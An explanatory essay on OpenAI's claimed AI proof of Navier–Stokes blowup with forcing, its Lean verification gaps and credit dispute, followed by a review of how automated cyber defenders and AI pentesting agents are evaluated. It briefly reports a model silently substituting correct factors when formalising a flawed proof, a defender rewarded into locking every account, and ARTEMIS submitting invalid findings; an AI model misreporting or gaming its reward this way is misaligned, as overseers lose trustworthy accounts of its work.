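∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0

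Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction) and f is an outside force. The condition ∇ · u = 0 means the fluid does not expand or compress. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* explains that Jean Leray showed in 1934 that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time. Nobody knew whether it stays smooth forever or whether the velocity can become infinite at some moment, which mathematicians call blowup.

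*Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) sets out OpenAI's theorem that blowup can happen for every positive viscosity. A smooth force confined to a bounded region can make the maximum speed of a fluid initially at rest grow without limit as time approaches 1, while the fluid's total energy stays bounded.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, allows versions of the problem with and without an outside force. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that OpenAI's result covers the versions with a force, whereas most people who refer to the problem mean the versions without one. The institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled", but that it would take its time over evaluating the work and assigning credit. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

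About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the cost at roughly $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices. OpenAI's researchers helped by passing key ideas between teams of agents, according to *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* (Metz, 2026).

### Which proof did Lean check?

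OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a formal proof in Lean. The Lean code compiled, and the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR that the community therefore seemed to agree that the result was correct. Independent review of the paper was incomplete in late September.

The mismatch between the paper and the Lean proof affects what people can learn more than whether the result is true. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, for example, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect argument for the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to put this argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the proof. Anyone who studied the original argument would still have learned the wrong factorisation.

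In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds the first m derivatives of a function's output using m + 4 derivatives of its input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 and is proved by a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues also found that a bound on pressure and its proof differ between the paper and the Lean version. They say the Lean proof doesn't establish that the paper's proof is correct, though they don't claim the paper is wrong. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times. If so, mathematicians who want to learn from the paper have to check its argument themselves.

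### The dispute over private drafts

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic but was acting in a personal capacity, had been working towards the same result for about a year. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Willison (2026), in a post also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying that they had put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, and that the company did not answer when he asked again about training.

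OpenAI acknowledges that rumours of a solution prompted it to start its run on 1 September. It denies using the pair's prompts or proofs and says its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. Buckmaster told NPR that there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that OpenAI knew more about the pair's work than it admitted.

The two sides also disagree about authorship. Buckmaster says OpenAI offered him credit on a paper that would leave out Alpöge. According to Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denies asking for Alpöge's removal. He has called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

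Starting a run because of a rumour is very different from training on someone's drafts. The public evidence establishes only the rumour.

### What mathematicians have learned from the proof

Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians told NPR they had learned very little. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones, but he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

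Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University have now done some of that rewriting, publishing a readable version in two parts that total more than 280 pages. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) builds a swirling flow that collapses towards a point and speeds up as it shrinks. This flow almost satisfies the equations, but some of the momentum is unaccounted for in a ring-shaped region around its axis. The missing part becomes infinite at the moment of blowup, so it can't count as part of the smooth outside force.

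Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, explain how rapid oscillations, or pulses, supply what is missing. The velocity in a pulse averages out to about zero, but the momentum it carries depends on products of velocities, which need not. In the simplest case,

average of a cos(Nφ) = 0, but average of (a cos(Nφ))² = a²/2

where a is the size of the pulse and Nφ is its rapidly changing phase. By choosing the sizes and directions of the pulses, the construction makes their average effect match the missing momentum. The surrounding flow first amplifies each pulse, then viscosity damps it, which keeps the pulse confined in space and time. Further rounds of corrections shrink the remaining errors until what is left is smooth enough to be the outside force.

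Lei and Ren simplified the paper's argument, though they claim no original mathematical contribution. They introduced a simpler linear model to explain the core of the flow and removed some intermediate steps from the corrections. People who can simplify an argument and keep it valid have probably understood it, so a working simplification is better evidence of learning than a statement that they understand.

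Their account also helps with the dispute over credit. It contrasts OpenAI's method with earlier constructions, including Alpöge and Buckmaster's, which use the flow already built to amplify finer and finer layers of oscillation. In OpenAI's construction, the pulses instead supply momentum missing from a collapsing flow. This difference makes direct copying of the published construction less likely, but the drafts could still have influenced the model in some other way.

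Not everyone in the field understands OpenAI's result yet. In November, *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026) reported that its authors had not finished reading OpenAI's paper. Newer results also still have to be digested. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed three on 20 November, all involving AI, in order of how well people had digested them.

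| Claimed result | What mathematicians have | State of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Blowup in the Euler equations (fluid flow without viscosity), with no outside force | A human-readable proof and a Lean proof | The most digested of the three |
| Blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force | A technically readable paper and a Lean proof | Strategy broadly clear, but the proof needs proper writing up |
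| The Generalized Riemann Hypothesis | An enormous Lean proof only | People are still trying to extract the strategy |

Michie's test could measure the progress. Researchers could give one group of doctoral students OpenAI's paper, another Lei and Ren's version, and a third only the earlier literature. After equal study time, all three groups would try problems that the proof's ideas should help with, such as deciding whether the construction still works when the equations change. If the group with OpenAI's paper did no better than the group with only the earlier literature, that would support the mathematicians' complaint.

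### Can a result be useful before anyone understands it?

A correct result can be useful to people who don't understand its proof. Most people who use a theorem have never read the proof. They only need to know the statement and that it is true. After OpenAI's result, for example, even mathematicians who haven't read the proof have no reason to spend years trying to prove that a smooth force always produces a smooth flow.

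Mathematicians used the result within weeks. In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) started from the properties of OpenAI's flow and asked what kind of force it needs. They proved that flows in a similar class do not blow up if the force is analytic in space, a stricter condition than being smooth. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) used the announcement to set a precise target for automated searches for blowup without a force.

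In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that an answer, even a formally certified one, doesn't count as a solution without a proof that mathematicians can understand and use. This is compatible with Duede's earlier argument about opaque systems, since a Lean proof can justify believing that blowup happens without helping anyone understand why.

Campante, in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, asks what use knowledge is if people cannot understand it well enough to apply it. He expects experts who can interpret a system's results to become more valuable, even though the system also erodes some of their expertise. The objection is strongest where the method matters more than the answer. Engineers already use the Navier–Stokes equations successfully, and Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight would offer a new toolkit for understanding complicated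 flows. Learning only that blowup can happen would provide very little of that toolkit.

Tao also worries that people lose what they would have learned from attempting a problem themselves. He told Metz that AI solving problems is like having machines lift weights for you at the gym. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes an October lecture in which he argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. Because reading a solution is a different exercise from finding one, his worry applies even when the machine's proof is clear.

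For a network defender, an answer without an explanation may be much more useful. If the system finds a pattern that reliably identifies attacks, the company can start blocking them before anyone understands why the pattern works. But attackers may change their methods once the blocking starts. Analysts have a better chance of guessing the new methods if they understand why the old pattern worked. Otherwise, they must wait for the system to find another.

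## Why is cyber defence hard to measure?

A company can't calculate what share of attacks a defender catches unless it knows how many attacks there were. It rarely knows this, because its records leave out intruders nobody noticed. Suppose attackers get into a network 20 times in a year. The defender catches 10 of them, and the company learns about two others when stolen files turn up for sale. Its records show that the defender caught 10 of 12 intruders, or 83%, but the real figure is 10 of 20, or 50%.

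*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes the lack of reliable labels for attacks as a chicken-and-egg problem, because developers need labelled attacks to build a detector and a detector to find the attacks. One of its suggestions is to check a random sample of labels by hand, but this works badly when attacks are rare. Suppose a network records a million events a day, 20 of them hostile, and the detector misses 10. Analysts would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen unflagged events to expect to find one of the missed attacks. The remedy for selective labels described earlier, diverting a sample of blocked connections, only helps with traffic that the defender blocked.

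A company can hire a red team so that it knows how many attacks took place, but the result covers only the attacks the red team thought of trying.

Good defence also leaves little to observe. Suppose a company suffers one serious breach every two years on average, and a new defender halves that rate. The chance of four years without a breach rises from 14% to 37%. Four years without a breach is therefore weak evidence that the defender works, since a company with a useless defender would still have a 14% chance of the same record.

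### The base rate

The base rate is how common the thing to be detected is among all the cases examined. In 2000, Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out what a low base rate does to alerts. He imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. So 20 records in a million are hostile. If I means that a record is hostile and A means that the detector raises an alert, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alerts that are real:

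P(I given A) = P(I) × P(A given I) / [P(I) × P(A given I) + P(not I) × P(A given not I)]

A detector might catch 99% of hostile records and wrongly flag only 0.1% of harmless ones. If it checks about a million records a day and 20 are hostile, it raises about 20 real alerts and 1,000 false ones, so only about 2% of its alerts are real. The same detector would look excellent in a test that contained more attacks.

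| Share of events that are hostile | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 90.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49.8% |
| 20 in 1,000,000 | 1.9% |

Catching every hostile record would hardly change the share of alerts that are genuine, but lowering the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001% would raise it to about two thirds. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure, because a detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.998% of records correctly.

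Axelsson thought that even one false alarm for every real one might be too many. He had found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of people who run power stations and paper mills suggested that most would have stopped trusting an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false.

His figures are assumptions, and counting records one by one makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. A detector needs to flag only one of the ten records that an intrusion leaves. If it had an independent 50% chance of catching each record, it would miss all ten in about one in a thousand intrusions. Developers could therefore accept a lower detection rate per record to reduce false alarms. But the ten records probably resemble each other, so a detector that misses one is likely to miss more.

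A second source of evidence can help much more. If another detector of the same quality flagged the same record, the chance that the record was hostile would rise from 2% to 95%, provided the two detectors' mistakes were independent. Their mistakes often won't be independent, since both may flag the same administrator for working late.

### The cost of acting on an alert

An automated defender has to decide what to do about an alert, and most actions interrupt somebody's work. Suppose isolating a machine costs c, and isolating it in time prevents a loss of L if an intruder is there. If the alert has a probability p of being real, isolation is worthwhile when

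p × L > c

With p at 2% and c at $500, L has to exceed $25,000. L may be that high for a server full of customer records but not for a receptionist's laptop, so the right response to the same alert depends on the machine.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal from a detector is expensive when few users are attackers, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes a policy of waiting before acting, which lets more evidence arrive but also gives a real intruder longer to work.

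A test that counts only the intrusions stopped ignores the working hours people lose to the defence, so a defender can score well while making the system unusable. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give the example of a program that learns to lock every account because nothing in its reward discourages it. A comparison with human analysts needs to count the working hours lost on both sides, including those lost when an analyst isolates the wrong machine.

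### Attackers who look for the weak point

As the attacks on KataGo showed, an opponent who looks for a weak point can push a system's results from its average towards its minimum. For a network defender, let p(a) be the share of past attacks that used technique a, and S(a) the chance that the defender stops that technique. The two scores are then:

average score = sum over all a of p(a) × S(a)

worst-case score = the smallest S(a)

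The two can rank defenders in opposite orders, as in this invented example.

| Technique | Share of past attacks | Defender A stops | Defender B stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious email attachment | 70% | 99% | 85% |
| Known software flaw | 28% | 95% | 85% |
| Stolen administrator password | 2% | 20% | 80% |
| **Average score** | | **96.3%** | **84.9%** |
| **Worst-case score** | | **20%** | **80%** |

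Attackers drop techniques that fail and repeat ones that work, so p(a) depends on which defender the company installs. If many companies bought Defender A, stolen passwords would soon account for more than 2% of attacks on them. By contrast, a disease does not become more common because a hospital's software tends to miss it.

Even the worst-case score can be too optimistic, because it covers only the techniques testers have tried, and the defence may score lower against one they haven't thought of.

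Arp and colleagues recommend assuming an attacker who targets the particular defender and, where possible, letting that attacker see how the defender works. The result then depends on the attacker's skill and how long the attacker searches for weaknesses, so developers should report both.

### Training a defender in a simulator

Most research on automated defenders avoids the missing-records problem by using a simulator such as CybORG, which is used in the CAGE challenges. At each step, the defender receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward. Over many games, it learns to choose actions that increase its total reward.

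In the second challenge, the defender observes a string of 52 bits, four for each of the 13 machines. Each machine's bits describe what the attacker has just done to it, such as scanning it or breaking in, and how much control the attacker has. By default the defender sees all the attacker's actions, which no real analyst can. Oesch and colleagues changed the simulator to use what they considered realistic chances of detection, such as 15% for starting a new process and 5% for opening a new session, and found that these settings affected the defender's performance. If those chances are independent, an attacker who does both has an 81% chance of going undetected.

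The attackers follow scripts. The second challenge uses two attackers, B-Line and Meander. B-Line is programmed with the fastest route to its target and takes almost the same path every time, while Meander explores each part of the network before moving on. A defender could do well against B-Line by learning to guard one path.

In the fourth challenge, the attacker chooses its next move at random, with fixed probabilities that depend on how far its attack on a machine has progressed. The defenders' actions take time, and restoring a machine takes five steps. Defenders lose points for disrupting simulated users and when the attacker completes a damaging action. Rice and colleagues found that they also lose one point for each attempt to restore a machine, a penalty missing from the challenge's published reward tables.

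The one-point charge for each attempt to restore a machine has a large effect on the comparison between the two reference defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Over 100 games each, KEEP averaged −187.3 and H-MARL Expert −136.4, a gap of 50.9 points. KEEP tried to restore a machine about 77 times per game and H-MARL Expert about 37 times, so restore charges account for about 40 points of the gap. Without them, H-MARL Expert would lead by only about 11 points. Some charge for the disruption is reasonable, but the simulator deducts the same amount for every machine, and a different amount would change the gap.

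Chance also affects scores. KEEP picks its actions partly at random, and its average over 100 games has a standard error of about 6.3 points, which is larger than the 4.65-point gap between the top two entries on the challenge's leaderboard. When Rice and colleagues made KEEP always take the action to which it gave the highest probability, the same trained program scored −552.

### New attackers, larger networks and real systems

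Oesch and colleagues point out that researchers often test a defender in the environment where it trained, which in other kinds of machine learning would amount to testing on the training data. A test in a different environment would be more useful.

Rice and colleagues provide the most striking evidence on new attackers. They kept the fourth challenge's network and the attacker's list of actions, but changed how often the attacker chose each action. After taking full control of a machine, the standard attacker spends half its moves exploring further if there is more to explore. In the same position, the new attacker spends 5% of its moves exploring and nearly all the rest doing damage. It also gains control faster and returns more often to machines it already holds.

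| | Standard attacker | More damaging attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187 | −1,116 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136 | −843 |

Both defenders lost about six times as many points. This attacker does more damage with each machine it takes, which would have increased any defender's losses, so the figures don't measure how much worse the defenders' decisions became. H-MARL Expert also still lost fewer points than the other defender. But the scores show that a published average is a poor guide to losses against a different attacker. Rice and colleagues set this attacker's probabilities by hand, and a search for the defenders' weaknesses might have found one that caused larger losses.

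Other results are mixed. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) cites an earlier test in the second challenge in which defenders did considerably worse against unfamiliar attack strategies. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) trained defenders against one of the two scripted attackers and tested them against both. It reports that the defenders could exploit the new attacker's weaknesses, and that they did about as well against unseen attackers as an earlier program with a different design. This is encouraging, but the two attackers, B-Line and Meander, follow fixed scripts with the same target, so neither can respond to the defender's habits.

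Larger networks raise a more basic problem, because an ordinary neural network accepts inputs of only one size. A defender trained on 52 bits cannot process the 56 that describe a network with one more machine, and companies often add machines. Graph neural networks avoid this by treating each machine as a point linked to its neighbours, so the same program can run on networks of different sizes. But the program may still defend a larger network poorly. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026) lists poor transfer between network configurations among the field's persistent problems.

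According to Rice and colleagues, nearly all the evidence for learned defenders comes from simulators and small test networks rather than real systems. Training can take thousands to millions of games, each starting from a clean network, and no company could reset its real network that often. Under its CASTLE programme, the US defence research agency DARPA plans to try such defenders on part of an existing network. Oesch and colleagues warn that even if a defender succeeds, retraining it for another organisation may be difficult because the available data, the network layout and the goals may all differ.

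### Pitfalls that researchers named years ago

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave five reasons why machine learning had done much less for intrusion detection than for tasks such as recommending products. Errors have serious consequences, good training data are scarce, and network traffic varies enormously. Detectors find unusual activity, but someone must still work out whether it is harmful. These problems also make it hard to design a sound evaluation.

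Arp and colleagues later listed ten pitfalls that apply to machine learning across computer security.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data don't represent what the system will meet |
| Label inaccuracy | Some "attacks" are harmless, or the reverse |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice |
| Spurious correlations | The system learns a shortcut unrelated to security |
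| Biased parameter selection | Developers tune settings on the test data |
| Inappropriate baseline | Nobody compares the system with simpler methods |
| Inappropriate measures | The score hides errors that matter in use |
| Base-rate fallacy | Readers forget how rare attacks are |
| Lab-only evaluation | No test comes close to real conditions |
| Inappropriate threat model | The test ignores attacks on the system itself |

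They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of these pitfalls in every one. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. When they surveyed the papers' authors, all 49 who replied agreed that their own work might suffer from at least one pitfall.

One of their experiments shows how several pitfalls can combine. They gave a detector of malicious Android apps 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores. It caught 96.4% of the malicious apps, but only 84.6% when those also came from Google Play. The address play.google.com was among the detector's five strongest signs that an app was harmless, so it had partly learned to recognise the app store. Its overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because harmless apps made up ten elevenths of the test.

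Newer research has problems too. McFadden and colleagues drew up a list of 11 pitfalls, checked 66 papers that applied deep reinforcement learning to security, and found an average of 5.8 pitfalls per paper. In 59% of the papers, the description of the simulated environment was at least partly incomplete, so another team might build a different environment and get different results. The review leaves out systems with several cooperating defenders, such as those in the fourth CAGE challenge.

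That challenge avoids inaccurate labels, since the simulator tracks which machines the attacker controls. But its standard evaluation script doesn't save this information, so outsiders can't check individual decisions from the results. The attacker is also present in every game, so defenders are never tested on whether they can avoid disrupting the company when there is no attack. The evaluation also still takes place only in a lab, against an attacker that never adapts.

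Benchmarks for language models have different faults. *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* reviews four of them. Its publisher, SentinelLABS, belongs to a company that sells security software and so has an interest in how buyers judge such products, but readers can easily check most of the criticisms against the benchmarks' designs. Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench is the most realistic of the four. A model searches 57 tables of logs to answer questions about eight attacks, and gets partial credit for correct steps. The average score was 0.249 out of 1 and the best was 0.368, both reported without confidence intervals. Newer models would probably do better, but the test would still cover only one fictional company with tidy records.

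SentinelLABS also complains that language models judge other language models in all four benchmarks, which is not quite right. By SentinelLABS's own account, Meta's CyberSOCEval uses a language model to help write the questions and ordinary software to mark the answers. CyberSOCEval also reports confidence intervals, which benchmarks commonly omit. Contamination is a more general problem, because all four benchmarks draw on well-known material that probably appears in the models' training data.

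### Why quiz scores and attack skill are weak evidence

In CyberSOCEval, a model reads a malware log or a threat report and has to pick the right answers from a list. Someone has already chosen the relevant document and written the questions. An analyst starts with a queue of alerts, has to choose which to follow and which logs to open, and loses time on a wrong choice. A model could therefore answer every question correctly and still follow the wrong alert in practice. SentinelLABS notes that none of the four benchmarks measures how long it takes to detect an attack, contain it or repair the damage.

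Skill in attack is closer to the real work, but attack and defence are different jobs. Suppose a network has 20 possible ways in, and a defender secures each with a probability of 95%. If the results are independent, the chance that all 20 are secure is only 36%. An attacker needs just one insecure way in and usually finds out at once whether an attempt has worked, while the defender may not find out for months. An attacker in a capture-the-flag contest also loses nothing by crashing the target, and never has to pick out 20 hostile events from a million, as a defender might.

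Attack and defence skills overlap. Someone who knows how intruders move through a network has a better idea of where to look for them, and a system that finds a flaw before attackers do gives the company a chance to fix it. But a flaw that a system finds in minutes can take weeks to patch, because the company first has to check that the patch doesn't break the software its staff rely on.

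## How do automated systems compare with security professionals?

Very few researchers have had people and an automated system defend the same network. Tests that include security professionals mostly measure attack skills, so they give only indirect evidence of how well automated systems defend networks.

### People and programs in the same defence game

Aref and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons, though they recruited IT workers rather than security analysts. Their game uses an imaginary cloud network with six points, each holding some data. In each of 40 rounds, the defender picks one point to protect and the attacker picks one to attack. The attacker succeeds unless both pick the same point. The score is the share of the data that stays safe.

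Four kinds of defender faced the same attacker, a program that learned from its own results as it played.

| Defender | Information |
|---|---|
| 40 people | A table of payoffs and the result of each round |
| 40 other people | The same, plus forecasts of where the attacker might go next |
| Basic learning program | The reward from each round |
| Forecasting program | The same, plus forecasts like those the second group saw |

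People protected 85.3% of the data without the forecasts and 85.9% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On average, people led both programs in the first ten rounds, trailed them in the next ten, and led again in the last twenty. The final gaps were small, and Aref and colleagues did not test them for statistical significance.

The game leaves little room for skill to show. Against an attacker who chooses at random, a defender who protected nothing would still keep five sixths of the data on average, or 83.3%. A defender who guessed would match the attacker one time in six and keep

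1 − (5/6 × 1/6) ≈ 86.1%

which is slightly more than the people managed. This doesn't mean they were only guessing. The attacker made about two thirds of its moves at random in the first ten rounds but only 8% in the last ten, and guessing would score less against an attacker that had learned where most of the data was.

The programs were also at a disadvantage because they had to learn the game within the same 40 rounds, and they made many of their early moves at random to explore. Defenders in the CAGE challenges train for thousands of games or more, so the people's lead in the later rounds is weak evidence of how people would compare with a fully trained program.

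People also repeated successful defences more often than random choice would, and failed ones less often, which the average score does not show. After a success, they chose the same point again 36% of the time with forecasts and 27% without. After a failure, they did so 13% and 8% of the time, compared with 17% for random choice. The programs showed no such pattern. An attacker who noticed it could infer that a point someone had just failed to defend would probably be undefended next time, but the attacker in this game did not model its opponent. Aref and colleagues suggest repeating the study with professional defenders, and estimate that it would need about 175 in each group to detect a small effect.

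### Eleven language models search the logs

In April 2026 Simbian, which sells AI products for cyber defence, published a test closer to an analyst's daily work. The Indian Express reports that in each run, a language model received between 75,000 and 135,000 log records, of which 1% to 5% came from an attack. The model had to find the attack records without hints and could see only ten records at a time. An updated version of *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) adds that the records are raw Windows logs and that the model answers with the times of the malicious events.

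Simbian tested 11 models on 26 attack scenarios, and none passed. No model found every malicious record in any of the 859 runs. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, covered about half of the attack stages but reported only 4% to 5% of the malicious records.

The figure for attack stages is more useful to a company than the figure for records, because a defender can act without finding every record an attack leaves. Missing half of the stages is still serious, especially if they include the early ones.

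The Indian Express also reports that Opus 4.6 saw 159 malicious records on average and reported 113 of them, or 71%. If 113 records were 4% to 5% of the total, a typical run contained roughly 2,300 to 2,800 malicious records, and the model saw fewer than 10% of them. It therefore missed more records by not searching in the right places than by failing to recognise attacks. Software that grouped related records, or showed more than ten at once, might improve the result considerably without a better model.

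The Indian Express gives no scores for human analysts on the same logs. Analysts who had to read 100,000 records ten at a time might also miss most of the attack, so the models' poor results don't show that people would do better. The test was easier than real work in one respect, since even 1% malicious records is 500 times the share in Axelsson's example of a small office network. Simbian has an interest in persuading companies that a general-purpose model cannot defend them by itself. The models it tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer the strongest available.

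### What counts as a successful defence?

In *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (2025), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured attack and defence in the same contest. They ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each between teams of agents built with CAI, all using the language model Claude Sonnet 4. Each team received an identical vulnerable machine and had one agent to protect it and another to attack the opponent's. The defending agent had full administrator access to its machine, while the attacking agent had only its target's address.

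The 46 team results look very different depending on the definition of success. The table gives counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Definition of success | Teams | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: get into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defence: patch at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defence: patch a flaw and keep all services available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defence: do both and keep the attacker out throughout | 7 | 15.2% |

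If patching one flaw counts as a successful defence, defenders succeeded nearly twice as often as attackers, a statistically significant difference. But 14 of the 25 teams that patched a flaw did not keep their services fully available. Under either of the stricter definitions of successful defence, Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between attack and defence.

Attackers got into 13 machines and 33 stayed safe, but under the strictest definition only 7 of those 33 count as fully defended. Many of the other 26 stayed safe because the attacker failed, whatever the defender did. Some of the 7 may also have faced an attacker who would have failed anyway, so even the strictest definition may give defenders too much credit. To tell how much the defender contributed, researchers would need to run the same attacker against some machines with no defender.

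Capturing a flag decided only 3 of the 11 matches with a winner. The other 8 depended on which team kept its services running, a skill that attack-only contests do not test.

Balassone and colleagues treat the 46 results as independent and call this conservative, which is true if machines that are easy to attack are also easy to patch. But the two teams in a match share the same type of machine, and a better attacker makes the opposing defender look worse, so the 46 results contain less information than 46 separate contests would. No people took part, so the matches compare attacking with defending, not a system with experts.

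### Ten professionals on a live network

The best evidence comparing automated systems with working professionals is about attack. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several automated agents look for flaws in a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They paid each professional a flat $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work.

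The researchers' own scaffold, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that assigns tasks to other agents and a separate part that checks findings before submitting them. The researchers tested two versions for 16 hours each but counted only the first ten hours. One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other used five different models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the agents carrying out the tasks.

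A participant's score is a sum over the flaws found:

total = sum of (technical complexity + severity)

Severity runs from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw. Complexity reflects how hard the flaw was to find and exploit, and is reduced slightly if the participant showed only that the flaw existed. The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS scored 95.2 and came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The GPT-5 version scored 53.2 and came seventh.

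The total score adds complexity to severity, but a company that wanted to fix its most dangerous flaws might care only about severity. Ranking all 15 participants, human and automated, by severity alone or by complexity alone gives a different order.

| Participant | Total | Severity alone | Complexity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional 1 | 1st (111.4) | 4th (44) | 1st (67.4) |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2nd (95.2) | 2nd (54) | 3rd (41.2) |
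| Professional 2 | 3rd (90.0) | 3rd (45) | 2nd (45.0) |
| Professional 4 | 4th (85.8) | 1st (64) | 9th (21.8) |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7th (53.2) | Joint 7th (29) | 6th (24.2) |

Professional 4 drops from first to ninth when the measure changes, but the mixed-model version's rank hardly changes. If severity counts w times as much as complexity, this version comes second or third for every value of w. Its high rank therefore doesn't depend on how Lin and colleagues combined severity and complexity.

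The choice of version matters much more. The ten professionals averaged 61.2 points. One version placed second, well above that average, and the other scored somewhat below it, so quoting only the second place leaves out the weaker of two attempts. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to the strength of the models, which is plausible, but each version was tried only once, so some of the gap could be luck.

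ARTEMIS also submitted false reports. Each version of ARTEMIS submitted 11 findings, of which 9 were valid for the version using mixed models and 6 for the version using GPT-5. Eight of the professionals submitted no invalid findings. The scoring formula does not deduct points for false reports, although in practice somebody has to investigate them. On the other hand, the top professional had a head start over everyone else, including ARTEMIS, because that person had explored the publicly visible part of the network before the test began.

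According to the abstract, "certain ARTEMIS variants" cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional tester. The version that came second may have cost a different amount. Even a cheap system may not replace a group of testers, because different people found different flaws. The professionals found 49 distinct flaws between them, and most of these were each found by only one or two people.

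Lin and colleagues also ran the GPT-5 version on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. It solved 48.6% of them, while GPT-5 in a simpler scaffold called CyAgent solved 45.9%. On the university network, the two systems scored 53.2 and 19.4 points, respectively. A developer who looked only at Cybench would have concluded that the scaffold made little difference.

The network had ordinary protections, but nobody was trying to keep the participants out. University staff watched it for signs of harm and helped fix the flaws, and a researcher watched the agents and could stop them. Participants were scored on the flaws they found, regardless of whether a defender would have noticed their activity. Ten professionals are also too few to show much about how the systems would rank against the profession as a whole.

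### AI teams in hacking contests

NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest that Hack The Box ran in November 2025, had far more participants. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* gives results for the 958 human teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one of its 36 challenges. People supervised the AI teams, so the contest compared people with AI agents to people without them.

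AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. Their advantage was largest on medium-difficulty challenges and smaller on the hardest ones.

Casual entrants probably explain part of the overall lead. Only 46% of human teams completed a challenge, compared with 73% of AI teams, and a team that has gone to the trouble of connecting an agent may be more serious about competing. If the solve rate means the average number of challenges per team, then among teams that solved anything the ratio falls to

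3.2 × 46 / 73 ≈ 2.0

Pogorelec (2026), *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. This may not show that the best people are still ahead of the best AI teams, because there were eight times as many human teams. If every team had been equally likely to come first, a human team would have done so 89% of the time.

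The smaller number of AI teams could also help explain why they all failed to solve the same three challenges, although this looks like better evidence of a limit on their abilities. If 1% of teams of either kind could solve a certain challenge, there would be a 30% chance that none of 120 independent AI teams solved it, while at least one of 958 human teams almost certainly would. A fairer comparison would repeatedly draw 120 human teams at random and count how often the best of them beat the best AI team.

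AI teams that solved challenges were slightly slower than human teams on average, but the best AI teams were three to four times faster than the best human teams.

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, tested agents that worked without supervision. They ran a 24-hour contest at a university. Its 17 challenges were newly written, which made contamination unlikely. They then tried each of four agent designs with three Claude models. The best of these 12 combinations earned 4,900 of the 7,700 available points for $96.32, enough for second place among the human teams.

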